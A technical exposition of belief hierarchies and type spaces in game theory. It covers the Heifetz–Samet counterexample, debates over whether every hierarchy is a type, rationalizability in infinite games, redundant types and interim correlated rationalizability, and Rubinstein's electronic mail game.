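| State Bob is certain of | u | x | y | z |
| State Bob is certain Ann is certain of | v | u | x | y |
| State Bob is certain Ann is certain Bob is certain of | w | v | u | x |

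Each row repeats the row above it, moved one place to the right, and adds a new number on the left. Ann's first-order belief concerns only the first row, whose entries she believes are independent and uniform. Her second-order belief also covers the second row. At this order, she is certain that the first entry of the true state equals the second entry of the state Bob is certain of, so x must lie in A₁. Her third-order belief puts x in A₂ as well.

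Ann can have all these beliefs, because every Aₖ is large enough to hold a uniformly distributed number. The beliefs are also coherent, because adding a row doesn't change the rows above it. But a type of Ann with these beliefs would have a single countably additive measure over S and Bob's types. That measure would give probability 1 to x appearing in each row from the second on, and therefore to x appearing in all of them. No state and type of Bob make this true, because x would have to belong to every Aₖ, and no number does.

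Requiring common certainty of coherence doesn't give Ann a type, because every chain of certainty she considers is already a coherent hierarchy in which everyone is certain of everyone's coherence. She has no type because of the points S leaves out. If we replace each Aₖ with the full interval from 0 to 1, S becomes compact, the same pattern of equal entries has a limit, and Ann has a type.

### Removing the hierarchies without types

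One can still reach the universal type space by starting with all coherent hierarchies and discarding those that can't be types. Heifetz and Samet first keep only the hierarchies whose measures, taken over all finite orders, extend to one countably additive measure. This removes Ann's hierarchy above, but a remaining hierarchy may assign positive probability to hierarchies of Bob that were just removed. They therefore keep only the hierarchies whose measures are concentrated on the other players' remaining hierarchies, and repeat this step.

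Brandenburger and Dekel needed only one infinite sequence of such steps, because their sets were measurable. Here the sets of surviving hierarchies may not be measurable, and "concentrated" means only that every measurable set containing the survivors has probability 1. A measure can be concentrated in this sense on every set in a shrinking sequence but not on their intersection, as with the sets Aₖ. So there may be more hierarchies to remove even after infinitely many steps.

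The process continues through the transfinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after an infinite sequence of earlier ones. It must stop because the hierarchies form a set and each step before the last removes at least one of them. The remaining hierarchies form exactly the universal type space, which is also the largest collection of hierarchies with countably additive limits that are all concentrated on one another.

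### Finitely additive beliefs

The argument that no type represents Ann's hierarchy relied on countable additivity, which not every theory of belief assumes. Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, notes that Savage's postulates, from which decision theorists often derive subjective probability, imply only finite additivity. A finitely additive measure can give probability 1 to each of infinitely many events and probability 0 to all of them happening together.

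Ann's hierarchy does have a type if beliefs only need to be finitely additive. Her probabilities for finite-order events are finitely additive, and a finitely additive measure always extends to a larger collection of events. But the extension is usually not unique. Meier cites a result of Heifetz that some coherent hierarchies have at least two finitely additive extensions. So a hierarchy that specifies beliefs of every finite order may not determine what the player believes about events that involve all orders at once.

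Whether a universal type space exists depends on which sets are measurable. Meier proves that one exists if we fix a suitable infinite cardinal and require only that intersections of fewer than that many measurable sets be measurable. Ordinary sigma-fields are one example. If every subset must be measurable, no universal type space exists when there are at least two players and two states of nature. Raising the cardinal doesn't solve the problem, because longer descriptions of the players' beliefs always include differences that shorter ones leave out.

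### "Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type"

Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, drew the opposite conclusion for measurable spaces with countably additive beliefs. His main theorem is that the universal type space contains all players' hierarchies. He argued that the 1999 example does not contradict this because it is not a hierarchy in his sense.

Pintér's hierarchies are sequences of measures in which each is a marginal of the next. The only sets of beliefs he makes measurable are those needed to express statements of the form "the player gives event E probability at least p". He contrasts this with the topological papers, each of which has its own notion of a hierarchy. The idea behind his theorem is that players learn nothing new about the world by thinking through their own beliefs, whereas he says they can learn something new this way in Heifetz and Samet's example.

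Ann's first-order belief leaves open whether x lies in A₁, but her second-order belief makes her certain that it does. Pintér's proof depends on excluding such changes. It uses one of his earlier theorems, which guarantees a limit if adding higher orders never changes the outer measure of a set. The example violates this condition, because the set of states in which x is outside A₁ has positive outer measure at the first order and outer measure 0 at the second.

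But Pintér's definition doesn't include this condition, and his two arguments that the example falls outside the definition are not convincing. One concerns a simplified version in which S is the interval from 0 to 1 and the smaller sets appear only as sets of beliefs. Ann's second-order belief would then not exist, because it would have to give probability 1 to a set that isn't measurable. That is correct for the simplified version, but Heifetz and Samet made S a product precisely so that every Aₖ would be part of S.

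In their version, Ann's second-order belief needs only measurable events. For each rational number q, she is certain that if the first entry of the true state is below q, Bob gives probability 1 to the second entry being below q, and the same holds with "above" in place of "below". Together, these countably many statements make the two entries equal, and Pintér's definition allows all of them.

Pintér also argues that Heifetz and Samet switch between two orderings of the factors of S × S, even though the diagonal depends on the ordering. But reordering the factors only relabels the points of the product, so measurable sets stay measurable and any measure carries over. The hierarchy in the table therefore seems to satisfy Pintér's definition as stated. If it does, his theorem can't hold for every hierarchy the definition covers. A theorem restricted to hierarchies that meet his condition on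 outer measure would not conflict with the example.

Gossner and Veiel (2026) write in *Strategic Type Spaces* that general measurable spaces raise extension questions "that depend on the chosen definition of a belief hierarchy". According to their footnote, Pintér asserts in the 2012 version of his paper that every hierarchy in his own space has a limit, and he distinguishes that space from the one in the counterexample. They don't judge his proof, and don't need to, because their own work concerns games with finitely many states of nature.

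Whether every hierarchy is a type depends on how "hierarchy" is defined. If a hierarchy must be a sequence of measures that has a suitable limit at every step, then every hierarchy is a type. If it can be any sequence whose measures agree with one another, and whose players are certain of this at all orders, then the 1999 example proves that some hierarchies have no type. A universal type space exists under either definition.

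Pintér also argued that the topological approach fails in a different way. *The non-existence of a universal topological type space* (Pintér, 2010) concludes that the category of topological type spaces has no universal member, so no topological type space contains all the others. This need not contradict Mertens and Zamir, who proved universality only for compact S and continuous maps. Pintér took the result as a reason to prefer measurable spaces. *Type space on a purely measurable parameter space* (Pintér, 2005) takes an intermediate approach, leaving S without a topology and restricting the beliefs.

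### Rationalizable choices in infinite games

Even when S is Polish and every coherent hierarchy with common certainty of coherence has a type, a player may lack a type because the hierarchy the player needs does not exist. Stuart Zoble examines this problem in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* for two players who know each other's utilities and choose from Polish sets. The question is whether every rationalizable choice is optimal for some type with common belief in rationality, as it is in finite games.

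In infinite games, even finding the rationalizable choices can take more than one infinite sequence of rounds. Suppose Ann and Bob each name a natural number, and each gets 1 for naming the higher number and 0 otherwise. A number is a best reply only if it is certain to win, because a high enough number wins with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The first round therefore eliminates 0, the next eliminates 1, and in the end no choice is left. If we instead rank all odd numbers above all even ones, keeping the usual order within each group, the even numbers are eliminated first, one per round. The number 1 beats every even number, so it is eliminated only after all of them are gone.

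A choice that is optimal under common belief in rationality always survives. To see why the converse is difficult, imagine that Ann must defend a choice against a sceptic. She names a belief about Bob's choice that makes hers optimal, and a set of choices to which that belief gives probability 1. The sceptic picks any choice from the set, and Ann must defend it on Bob's behalf in the same way. She loses if she ever reaches a choice she cannot defend. Zoble proves that a choice is rationalizable exactly when Ann can win this game.

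A type requires Ann to have an answer to each challenge, and the belief she ascribes to Bob must depend measurably on his choice, because her second-order belief is a measure over pairs of Bob's choice and his belief. If her answers meet this condition at every stage, she can combine them into a hierarchy with common belief in rationality. When there are infinitely many challenges, she may be able to answer every one even though no measurable rule gives the answers.

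### Two games in which a type is missing

A set without a length is enough to produce a failure. Let D be such a set of numbers between 0 and 1, for example V. In a symmetric game from Zoble's paper, both players choose a number from 0 to 2, and their utilities have these consequences:

- A choice in D is optimal only for a player who is certain that the other chooses 1.
- A choice from 0 to 1 outside D is optimal only for a player who thinks the other's choice is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
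- A choice above 1 is never optimal.

The choices above 1 work as bets that make the other two conditions exact. For a short or long interval I, a bet on I has an expected utility just below

1 + (probability of I) − (length of I),

and other bets on the same interval come as close to this amount as one likes. A choice outside D earns 1 if the other player chooses a number from 0 to 1. Under the uniform belief every bet earns slightly less than 1. Under any other belief about those numbers, some interval is more probable than its length, and a good enough bet on it earns more than 1.

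Every choice from 0 to 1 is rationalizable because it is optimal for some belief about choices in that range. If Ann makes a choice outside D, she must believe that Bob's choice is uniformly distributed. If she also believes that he chooses optimally, she must be certain that if his choice is in D, he is certain she will choose 1, and that otherwise he believes her choice is uniformly distributed. Her second-order belief assigns a probability to the event that Bob is certain she will choose 1, which for her is the same as the event that his choice is in D. The uniform measure would then have to assign D a probability, which it can't do because D is not measurable.

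So the equivalence fails for some games with bounded utilities under the usual axioms of set theory, which include the axiom of choice. One might object that it fails because the game involves an event to which the players can't assign a probability. Zoble's other example avoids this objection but assumes the continuum hypothesis, according to which every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute this hypothesis.

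In this game, choosing 0 is optimal only for a player with a uniform belief about the other's choice. Every other choice x up to 1 is optimal only for a player who is certain that the other chooses φ(x), where φ is a function from choices to choices. To justify choosing 0, Ann must therefore have a uniform belief about Bob's choice and be certain that, if he chooses x, he expects her to choose φ(x). Her second-order belief then amounts to a measure on the graph of φ, the set of all pairs (x, φ(x)).

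The function is built so that no such measure exists. A set is *meager* if it is a countable union of sets that are not dense in any interval. Under the continuum hypothesis, one can put the numbers from 0 to 1 in one list and the relevant meager sets in another, so that every item has only countably many before it in its list. One then goes through the numbers in order, choosing each φ(x) to be outside all the meager sets listed so far and different from all earlier values. As a result, every meager set in the list contains φ(x) for only countably many x.

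However, every probability measure on the interval gives probability 1 to some meager set. If Ann had a measure on the graph, it would give probability 1 to countably many pairs. At least one choice of Bob's would then have positive probability, but under the uniform belief each choice has probability 0.

In this game, both players can assign a probability to every event about whether a choice is optimal for a belief. Ann still can't combine the required beliefs, so she lacks even a second-order belief. In Heifetz and Samet's example, she has a belief at every finite order and lacks only a measure that combines them.

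### When the equivalence holds

The positive results depend on how regular the utilities are. I. Arieli proved the equivalence for continuous utilities in 2010, and Zoble extends it to utilities that are pointwise limits of continuous functions. Utilities are bounded in every case below.

| Utilities | Sets of choices | Axioms beyond the usual ones |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Polish | None |
| Pointwise limits of continuous functions | Polish and locally compact | None |
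| Borel measurable | Polish | A limited form of projective determinacy |
| Projective | Polish | Projective determinacy |

Projective sets are those obtained from Borel sets by repeatedly taking projections and complements. Determinacy axioms state that in certain infinite games of perfect information, one of the players has a winning strategy. They matter here because they imply that one can choose an element from each of many sets in a measurable way.

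Zoble shows that the general equivalence needs exactly this kind of selection. The measurable uniformization principle states that, given a non-empty set of real numbers for each x in some set of positive length, a Borel function picks a member of the set for almost every such x. The principle holds if and only if the equivalence holds for every relation between choices and beliefs on Polish sets, such as "is a best reply to". The principle also implies that every set of real numbers has a well-defined measure, so it contradicts the axiom of choice. For Borel measurable utilities, Zoble's proof needs the extra axiom, and the paper leaves open whether a counterexample exists at the corresponding level of complexity.

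### Assumptions that avoid these failures

Coherent hierarchies without types can arise only when an analyst starts with hierarchies rather than a type space, and they don't arise if the sigma-field on S is the Borel sigma-field of some Polish topology. It doesn't matter which topology, because the measurable sets of beliefs depend only on the sigma-field. Finite sets meet this condition, as do lists of real-valued parameters, the continuous utility functions on a compact metric set of outcomes, and any Borel subset of these. The rational numbers also qualify, since we can treat them as a countable set of isolated points. Balbus and colleagues use Polish spaces too, defining coherence for an arbitrary sequence of them before saying what the beliefs are about.

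For rationalizable choices, the analyst also needs regular utilities. This requirement poses no difficulty when there are finitely many choices and utilities lie between 0 and 1, even if infinitely many utility functions are possible. We can treat each pair of a choice and a utility function as a single item. These pairs form a compact set, and the relation "this choice is optimal under this utility function and this belief" is closed, so Zoble's theorem for compact sets applies.

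Utilities may also jump, as in auctions. Suppose Ann and Bob can bid any amount from 0 to 10 for the painting. If d is Ann's bid minus Bob's, her probability of winning is 1 when d > 0, 1/2 when d = 0 and 0 when d < 0. As a function of d, this probability is the pointwise limit of the continuous functions 1/2 + nd, cut off at 0 and 1, as n grows. Her utility is therefore also a pointwise limit of continuous functions, and every rationalizable bid has a type that justifies it. The same is true if each bidder's value is either 4 or 8 and the other doesn't know which, because two possible values add only finitely many cases.

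## Different types with the same hierarchy

Several types in the same type space can have the same hierarchy of beliefs. Theorists call such types redundant, but merging them can change which choices are rationalizable, even though it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about S at any order.

Mertens and Zamir gave a condition that excludes redundant types. It uses the smallest sigma-field that contains the events about S and, whenever it contains an event E, also contains the events "Ann gives E probability at least p" and "Bob gives E probability at least p" for every p. A type space is non-redundant if, for any two of its states of the world, some event in this sigma-field contains one and not the other. Mertens and Zamir proved that a non-redundant type space is a relabelled copy of a belief-closed subset of the universal type space. A redundant type space is not such a copy, because the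 universal type space has only one type for each hierarchy.

### Finding redundant types

Comparing two hierarchies order by order could go on forever, but for finite type spaces, *When do types induce the same belief hierarchy?* gives a procedure that always ends. It starts with all of a player's types in one group. In each round, two types stay together only if they assign the same probability to every pair consisting of an element of S and a group of the other player's types from the previous round. The procedure ends when a round splits no group.

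After round k, two types are in the same group exactly when they have the same kth-order beliefs, so each final group consists of the types that share a whole hierarchy. With two players and N types in total, at most N − 2 rounds can split a group, because there are two groups at the start and never more than N.

The paper's example can be recast as an auction with values of 4 and 8. These are Ann's beliefs about Bob's value and type:

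| Ann's type | (4, β₁) | (4, β₂) | (4, β₃) | (8, β₂) | (8, β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| α₂ | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| α₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

And these are Bob's beliefs about Ann's:

| Bob's type | (4, α₁) | (4, α₂) | (8, α₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| β₂ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| β₃ | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

In round 1, only the probabilities of the values matter. All of Ann's types assign probability 1/2 to Bob's value being 4, so they stay in one group. Bob's types β₁ and β₃ assign probability 3/4 to Ann's value being 4, while β₂ assigns it 1/4, so β₂ gets its own group.

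In round 2, Ann's types α₁ and α₂ both give probability 1/2 to Bob having value 4 and a type in {β₁, β₃}, and 1/2 to him having value 8 and type β₂. They assign different probabilities to β₁ and β₃ individually, but this doesn't separate them in this round because β₁ and β₃ are still in the same group. Type α₃ pairs value 8 with {β₁, β₃} and value 4 with β₂, so it goes into a separate group from α₁ and α₂.

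In round 3, β₁ and β₃ both assign probability 3/4 to Ann having value 4 and a type in {α₁, α₂}, so they stay in the same group and the procedure ends. Types α₁ and α₂ are redundant, as are β₁ and β₃.

One can compare types from two type spaces on the same S by putting all the types in one table and running the procedure on it. A version with sigma-fields instead of groups works for infinite type spaces, as long as countably many events generate all the events about S. This version builds Mertens and Zamir's sigma-field round by round.

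A hierarchy morphism is a map that sends each type to a type with the same hierarchy. It need not be a type morphism. For example, merging the redundant types above gives a smaller type space with two types for each player. There is a type morphism from the large space to the small one, but none in the other direction. Such a morphism would have to send Ann's merged type to either α₁ or α₂, but each of Bob's types in the large space assigns positive probability to both.

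The generalized type morphisms mentioned earlier require beliefs to match only for groups of types. In the notation used earlier for type morphisms, the condition for Ann is that

Σ ĝ₁(τ₁(t))(s, r) = Σ g₁(t)(s, t*)

for every s and every final group G of Bob's types in the second space. The left-hand sum runs over the types r in G, and the right-hand sum over the types t* that τ₂ sends into G. The map back from the small type space meets this condition, since only the total probability of {α₁, α₂} counts. *When do types induce the same belief hierarchy?* proves that these are exactly the hierarchy morphisms, so one can test whether one type space contains another without computing any hierarchy.

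### A game in which merging types matters

Ely and Pęski, in *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability*, describe a game with two equally likely states, + and −. Ann and Bob each choose a, b or c, and both have these utilities:

| Own choice and state | Other chooses a | Other chooses b | Other chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in state + | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| b in state + | −10 | 1 | −10 |
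| a in state − | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| b in state − | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| c in either state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In state +, the players want to choose the same action from a and b, and in state −, they want to choose different ones. A failed attempt lowers a player's payoff by 10, and choosing c avoids the risk of this loss.

In the first type space, each player has two types. One can picture each player privately tossing a fair coin, with the state being + if the coins match and − if they don't. Ann then has these beliefs about the state and Bob's coin:

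| Ann's type | (+, heads) | (+, tails) | (−, heads) | (−, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Bob's beliefs about Ann are the same. Every type gives each state probability 1/2, so the partitioning procedure ends after one round without splitting anything. All four types therefore have the same hierarchy, in which the states are equally likely, the other player thinks so too, and so on.

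Suppose Bob chooses a after heads and b after tails. If Ann has heads, she expects that either the state is + and Bob chooses a, or the state is − and Bob chooses b. Choosing a earns her 1 in both cases. If she has tails, she expects that either the state is − and Bob chooses a, or the state is + and Bob chooses b, so choosing b earns her 1 in both cases. She should therefore follow the same rule as Bob. When both follow it, they always coordinate, although neither knows the state. The reverse rule, b after heads and a after tails, also works. If each expects the other to choose c, both should choose c. All three choices are therefore rationalizable for every type.

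Now merge each player's types. In the reduced type space, each player has one type, which gives each state probability 1/2. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose a with probability q, b with probability r, and c otherwise. Whichever state it is, his choice has these probabilities, so her expected utility from a is

q · (1 − 10)/2 + r · (−10 + 1)/2 − 10(1 − q − r) = −4.5(q + r) − 10(1 − q − r).

This is never above −4.5. The same is true of b by symmetry, so c is the only rationalizable choice. The universal type space has a single type with this hierarchy, which behaves like the one in the reduced space. An analyst who uses the universal type space therefore predicts c for anyone with these beliefs and misses the coordination that the coins make possible.

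### Correlation with the state

Neither Ann nor Bob learns anything about the state from their own coin, but the two coins together determine it. Ann can therefore expect Bob's choice to vary with the state even though he has no information about it. In the reduced type space Bob has only one type, so Ann can't expect this if each player's choice may depend only on that player's type.

Her beliefs about S don't include this connection at any order, because Bob's beliefs are the same after heads as after tails. The merging map is a type morphism, so a type morphism can change the rationalizable choices while preserving every hierarchy.

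Game theorists had long known that private signals can create new equilibria by letting players coordinate their choices. Ely and Pęski stress that their example is different, because in their setting signals correlated only with one another never add a rationalizable choice. If the coins had no connection with the state, for instance, a and b would still earn at most −4.5 on average.

The types needn't determine the state, either. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) give an example in *Interim correlated rationalizability*. Player 1 can take a safe utility of 3/5 or a bet that earns 1 if player 2 chooses left in the first state or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 is always indifferent between left and right. If each player has one type and thinks the states equally likely, the bet has an expected utility of 1/2 whatever player 1 expects player 2 to choose, so only the safe option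 is rationalizable.

In a second type space with the same hierarchies, each player has two types. If player 1 learned player 2's type, the probability of the more likely state would rise only to 2/3. Player 1 can expect each type of player 2 to make the choice that matches the state that is more likely given that type. The bet then has an expected utility of 2/3, which is better than 3/5.

### Beliefs about conditional beliefs

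Ely and Pęski add the missing information to the hierarchy. For each of Bob's types, they ask what Ann would believe about the state if she learned that Bob had that type. Her first-order belief in the new hierarchy is a probability distribution over these conditional beliefs. Her second-order belief is a joint distribution over her conditional beliefs and Bob's first-order beliefs, and higher orders follow in the usual way. Ely and Pęski call the result a Δ-hierarchy, because its basic uncertainty is over Δ(S) instead of S.

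In the type space with coins, Ann gives probability 1/2 to becoming certain of + and 1/2 to becoming certain of −. In the reduced one, she is certain that she would still find the states equally likely, so her first-order beliefs already differ between the two type spaces. Ann's heads and tails types, however, have the same Δ-hierarchy, because both give the same probabilities to becoming certain of each state. Both types also have the same rationalizable choices in every game. The paper's main theorem is that two types, from any two type spaces, have the same rationalizable choices in all games if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy.

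The usual methods of constructing a universal type space also work for Δ-hierarchies, since Δ(S) is Polish when S is. The partitioning procedure works for them too. If we put the types of both versions of the game in one table and use conditional beliefs, the procedure's first round separates the types with coins from those without.

This approach keeps the original notion of rationalizability, but the analyst has to know more about the players. An analyst could in principle learn Ann's ordinary hierarchy by asking her about the state and about Bob's opinions. Her Δ-hierarchy also depends on what she would conclude from learning Bob's type, which in the example means learning something about Bob other than his beliefs about S. An analyst who doesn't know about the coins has no obvious way to ask her about this. The theorem is also limited to two players. Extending it to more would require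 deciding what Ann might learn about several opponents at once and whether their choices may be correlated.

### Interim correlated rationalizability

Dekel and colleagues keep the ordinary hierarchy and change the theory of choice. They compare two solution concepts, both called interim because each player chooses knowing their own type. Both remove choices in rounds, separately for each type. A choice survives a round for Ann's type t if it is a best reply to some forecast, a probability measure ν over Bob's type t*, the state s and Bob's choice d. The forecast must match t's belief about s and t*, and may give positive probability only to choices that have survived so far for t*.

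Interim independent rationalizability, which Ely and Pęski use for two players, also requires Bob's choice to depend only on his type:

ν(t*, s, d) = g(t)(s, t*) · σ(t*)(d).

Here σ(t*)(d) is the probability that Bob chooses d if his type is t*. Interim correlated rationalizability lets this probability vary with the state:

ν(t*, s, d) = g(t)(s, t*) · σ(t*, s)(d).

With this change, Ann no longer needs the coins. Whatever she believes about the state, she can expect Bob to choose a in state + and b in state −, and then a earns her 1 for certain. If she expects the reverse, b earns her 1. If she expects c in both states, c is best. Bob can reason in the same way, so no choice is ever removed:

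| Solution concept | Two types for each player | One type for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Interim independent rationalizability | a, b, c | c |
| Interim correlated rationalizability | a, b, c | a, b, c |

Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy always have the same interim correlated rationalizable choices, even if they come from different type spaces. In the first round of elimination, Ann can pair each state with any choice of Bob's, so only her first-order belief matters. The choices that survive this round for Bob depend on his first-order belief. In the second round, Ann therefore needs only her joint belief about the state and Bob's first-order belief, which is her second-order belief. The same argument applies to every higher order.

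They also derive both concepts from assumptions about the players' reasoning. If the players are rational, and there is common belief in rationality and in the beliefs that the type space describes, the possible choices are exactly the interim correlated rationalizable ones. The independent version also requires, at every order, that each player treats an opponent's type as containing everything relevant to that opponent's choice.

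The correlated version suits an analyst who knows only the players' hierarchies. Dekel and colleagues note that every choice it allows is an equilibrium choice for some type with the same hierarchy in a larger type space. The analyst can't rule out that the players are in that larger space, so ruling out the choice would require information beyond the hierarchies.

The drawback is that the predictions are weaker, and some of the behaviour allowed looks odd. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob can bet on one of two equally likely states. If both bet, the loser pays the winner 3, and each bettor also pays a fee of 1. The winner gains 2, the loser loses 4, and someone who bets alone loses 1. If Bob's decision is independent of the state, Ann loses 1 on average by betting, however likely he is to bet, so interim independent rationalizability rules out betting.

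But if Ann expects Bob to bet only in the state in which she would win, betting earns her an expected 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Bob can have the mirror-image belief about her. Interim correlated rationalizability therefore allows both to bet, although they agree on the odds and together lose 2 when both bet. Each expects the other to bet only in the state in which the other would lose, even though the other does not know the state.

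Dekel and colleagues defend such beliefs by treating the state as another player's choice. Many theorists already allow Ann to think that two opponents' choices are correlated even if the opponents act separately, because the correlation may reflect only her own uncertainty about both. If she doesn't know what will lead Bob to pick one rationalizable choice over another, Dekel and colleagues see no reason why this uncertainty must be independent of her uncertainty about the state. The defence is stronger for the coordination game, where the coins easily explain the correlation, than for the bet, where each player must expect to benefit from the correlation.

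A compromise would allow correlation between opponents' choices but not between those choices and the state. Dekel and colleagues object that its predictions could change if the analyst adds a player who has no effect on the game. Suppose a third person knows the state and makes a choice that affects nobody's utility. Ann could then think that Bob's bet is correlated with this person's choice and, through it, with the state, so betting would become rationalizable again. The analyst would have to list every bystander whom a player might consider well informed.

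### Parameters missing from S

A third response treats redundant types as a sign that S is too small. Liu (2009), in *On redundant types and Bayesian formulation of incomplete information*, showed that, under a mild condition called separativity, adding parameters to S can turn any redundant type space into a non-redundant one. Ignoring the added parameters at every order of belief then recovers the original hierarchies.

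In the coordination game, the missing parameters are the results of the coin tosses. Once S includes these results as well as the state, Ann's two types have different first-order beliefs and are no longer redundant. If her coin lands heads, she thinks Bob's landed heads in state + and tails in state −. If hers lands tails, she thinks the opposite.

According to Liu, redundant types can lead to different equilibria only because players are uncertain about something the analyst left out, so analysts should use a non-redundant type space unless they think they have specified S wrongly. Partition models represent a player's information by grouping together the states that the player can't tell apart. *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information* (Liu 2015) shows that every such model consists of a unique non-redundant model and a unique correlating device that is "individually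 uninformative". In the coordination game, the non-redundant model has a single type for each player, and the coins are the device.

This approach explains where the extra choices come from, and it lets the analyst keep ordinary hierarchies and the independent version of rationalizability. But the hierarchies are now about a larger S, and knowing the players' beliefs about the original S still isn't enough to predict their choices. The analyst has to guess which additional facts matter, and these facts may have no direct effect on anyone's utility. In principle, anything two players might notice could serve as a correlating device. Liu (2009) also considers using the players' sets of choices to limit the added parameters when the aim is to predict equilibria, which would make the search more manageable.

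The choice between these responses depends mainly on what the analyst knows. An analyst who can identify a likely source of correlation can add it to S and get sharper predictions. Dekel and colleagues themselves recommend a concept like the independent one for studying the effects of particular kinds of correlation. An analyst who can neither identify a source of correlation nor rule one out is better off with the correlated concept.

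### When redundant types make no difference

Dekel and colleagues report that the two versions of rationalizability agree in two-player games in which each player knows his or her own value, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them in games such as the auction with private values. Ann's expected utility from a bid in that auction depends only on how likely each of Bob's bids is, so it makes no difference to her whether his bid is correlated with anything else she doesn't know. The redundant types α₁ and α₂ can therefore make the same bids if they have the same value. In the coordination game, by contrast, each player's utility depends on a state that neither knows, as it would in an auction for a painting that might be a copy.

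The two versions also agree in games with strategic complementarities, where a player gains more from raising their own choice when others raise theirs. And they agree whenever interim correlated rationalizability leaves only one choice, because the independent version never allows a choice that the correlated one excludes.

Redundancy also has no effect on common belief in rationality if S contains the players' choices as well as everything that affects their utilities. Ann's expectation that Bob will choose a in state + and b in state − is then part of her first-order belief. That belief alone determines which choices are optimal for her, and her second-order belief alone determines whether she believes in Bob's rationality. Types with the same hierarchy therefore support the same choices.

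De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, proved a similar result for players who know each other's utilities and have lexicographic beliefs, which are lists of probability measures in which later measures break ties left by earlier ones. De Vito calls two type spaces hierarchy-equivalent if they generate the same set of hierarchies. A player is cautious if they rule out none of their opponents' choices entirely. The same choices are compatible with caution and a form of common belief in cautious rationality in all hierarchy-equivalent type spaces, however many redundant types they contain.

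## Replacing a hierarchy by a simpler one

Applied economists usually write down a few types for each player and hope that these come close enough to the players' real beliefs. The universal type space is vast even when S has only two elements, such as when a painting is either genuine or a copy. Gossner and Veiel point out that this vastness makes it hard to elicit players' higher-order beliefs or to decide what information to give them.

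### Finite approximations

Mertens and Zamir proved that games with finitely many states of the world can approximate any game with incomplete information. In the universal type space, hierarchies from finite belief-closed subsets come arbitrarily close to every hierarchy. The approximation is in the product topology, which Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) discuss in *Topologies on types*. A sequence of types converges to a type t in this topology if, for every k, their kth-order beliefs converge weakly to t's kth-order belief.

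Suppose Ann thinks Bob's probability that the painting is a copy could be anything from 0 to 1, and spreads her own probability evenly over that interval. No finite type space contains her hierarchy, because Bob would need infinitely many types. But an analyst can approximate her hierarchy by giving Bob ten types, with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and having Ann consider them equally likely. A hundred or a thousand evenly spaced types give a closer approximation. The analyst can treat later orders in the same way up to some order k and choose any beliefs beyond that, so finitely many types are enough. As k grows and the spacing shrinks, the hierarchies of these finite types converge to Ann's.

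Convergence of this kind doesn't require all orders of belief to converge at the same speed. Each type in the sequence may differ completely from the limit at some high order, as long as that order keeps rising along the sequence. This wouldn't matter if high orders had little effect on what players do.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that high orders can matter a great deal. Two players face one of two possible games, and only one player learns which. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give a version in which each player either attacks or holds back. The utilities depend on a number θ:

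| Own choice | Other attacks | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ | θ − 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players are certain at every order that θ is 0.4. Attacking is then a best reply for a player who thinks the other will attack with probability at least 0.6, and holding back is a best reply for one who thinks this probability is at most 0.6. Both choices are therefore rationalizable.

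Now suppose θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with probability 1/2 each, and only Ann learns which. If θ is 0.4, her computer automatically sends Bob's computer a message. Each computer answers every message it receives, but every message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends with the first loss. A player's type is the total number of messages that the player's computer has sent and received, except that Ann's type is −1 if θ is −0.4.

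| Type | What the player is certain of | Belief about the other's type |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, −1 | θ is −0.4 | 0 |
| Bob, 0 | Neither value of θ | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 |
| Ann, 1 | θ is 0.4 | 0 with probability 2/3, 2 with probability 1/3 |
| Bob, 2 | θ is 0.4, and Ann is certain of it | 1 with probability 2/3, 3 with probability 1/3 |
| Ann, 3 | θ is 0.4, Bob is certain of it, and he is certain that she is | 2 with probability 2/3, 4 with probability 1/3 |

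Ann's type −1 holds back, because attacking would earn her −0.4 at best. Bob's type 0 therefore expects at most

2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8

from attacking, so he holds back too. Ann's type 1 is certain that θ is 0.4, but she gives probability 2/3 to Bob's being type 0. Attacking earns her at most

2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ −0.27.

The same sum applies to Bob's type 2, then to Ann's type 3, and so on. Nobody attacks, however many messages get through.

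Ann's type 99 has the same beliefs through order 99 as a player for whom θ = 0.4 is common certainty, yet she has only one rationalizable choice and that player has two. This would be true even if the computers lost only one message in a thousand. A player who had received no answer would still think it slightly more likely that the message had been lost than that the answer had. The player would then think the other attacks with probability below 1/2, and attacking requires a probability of 0.6.

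The direction of the effect depends on the value of θ at the start of the chain. Suppose θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4 when Ann sends no message. Her type −1 then attacks whatever Bob does, Bob's type 0 expects at least 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6 from attacking, and every later type expects at least 2/3 × 0.4 − 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07, so every type attacks. Two versions of Ann's type 99 can therefore have the same first 99 orders of beliefs and still have to make opposite choices.

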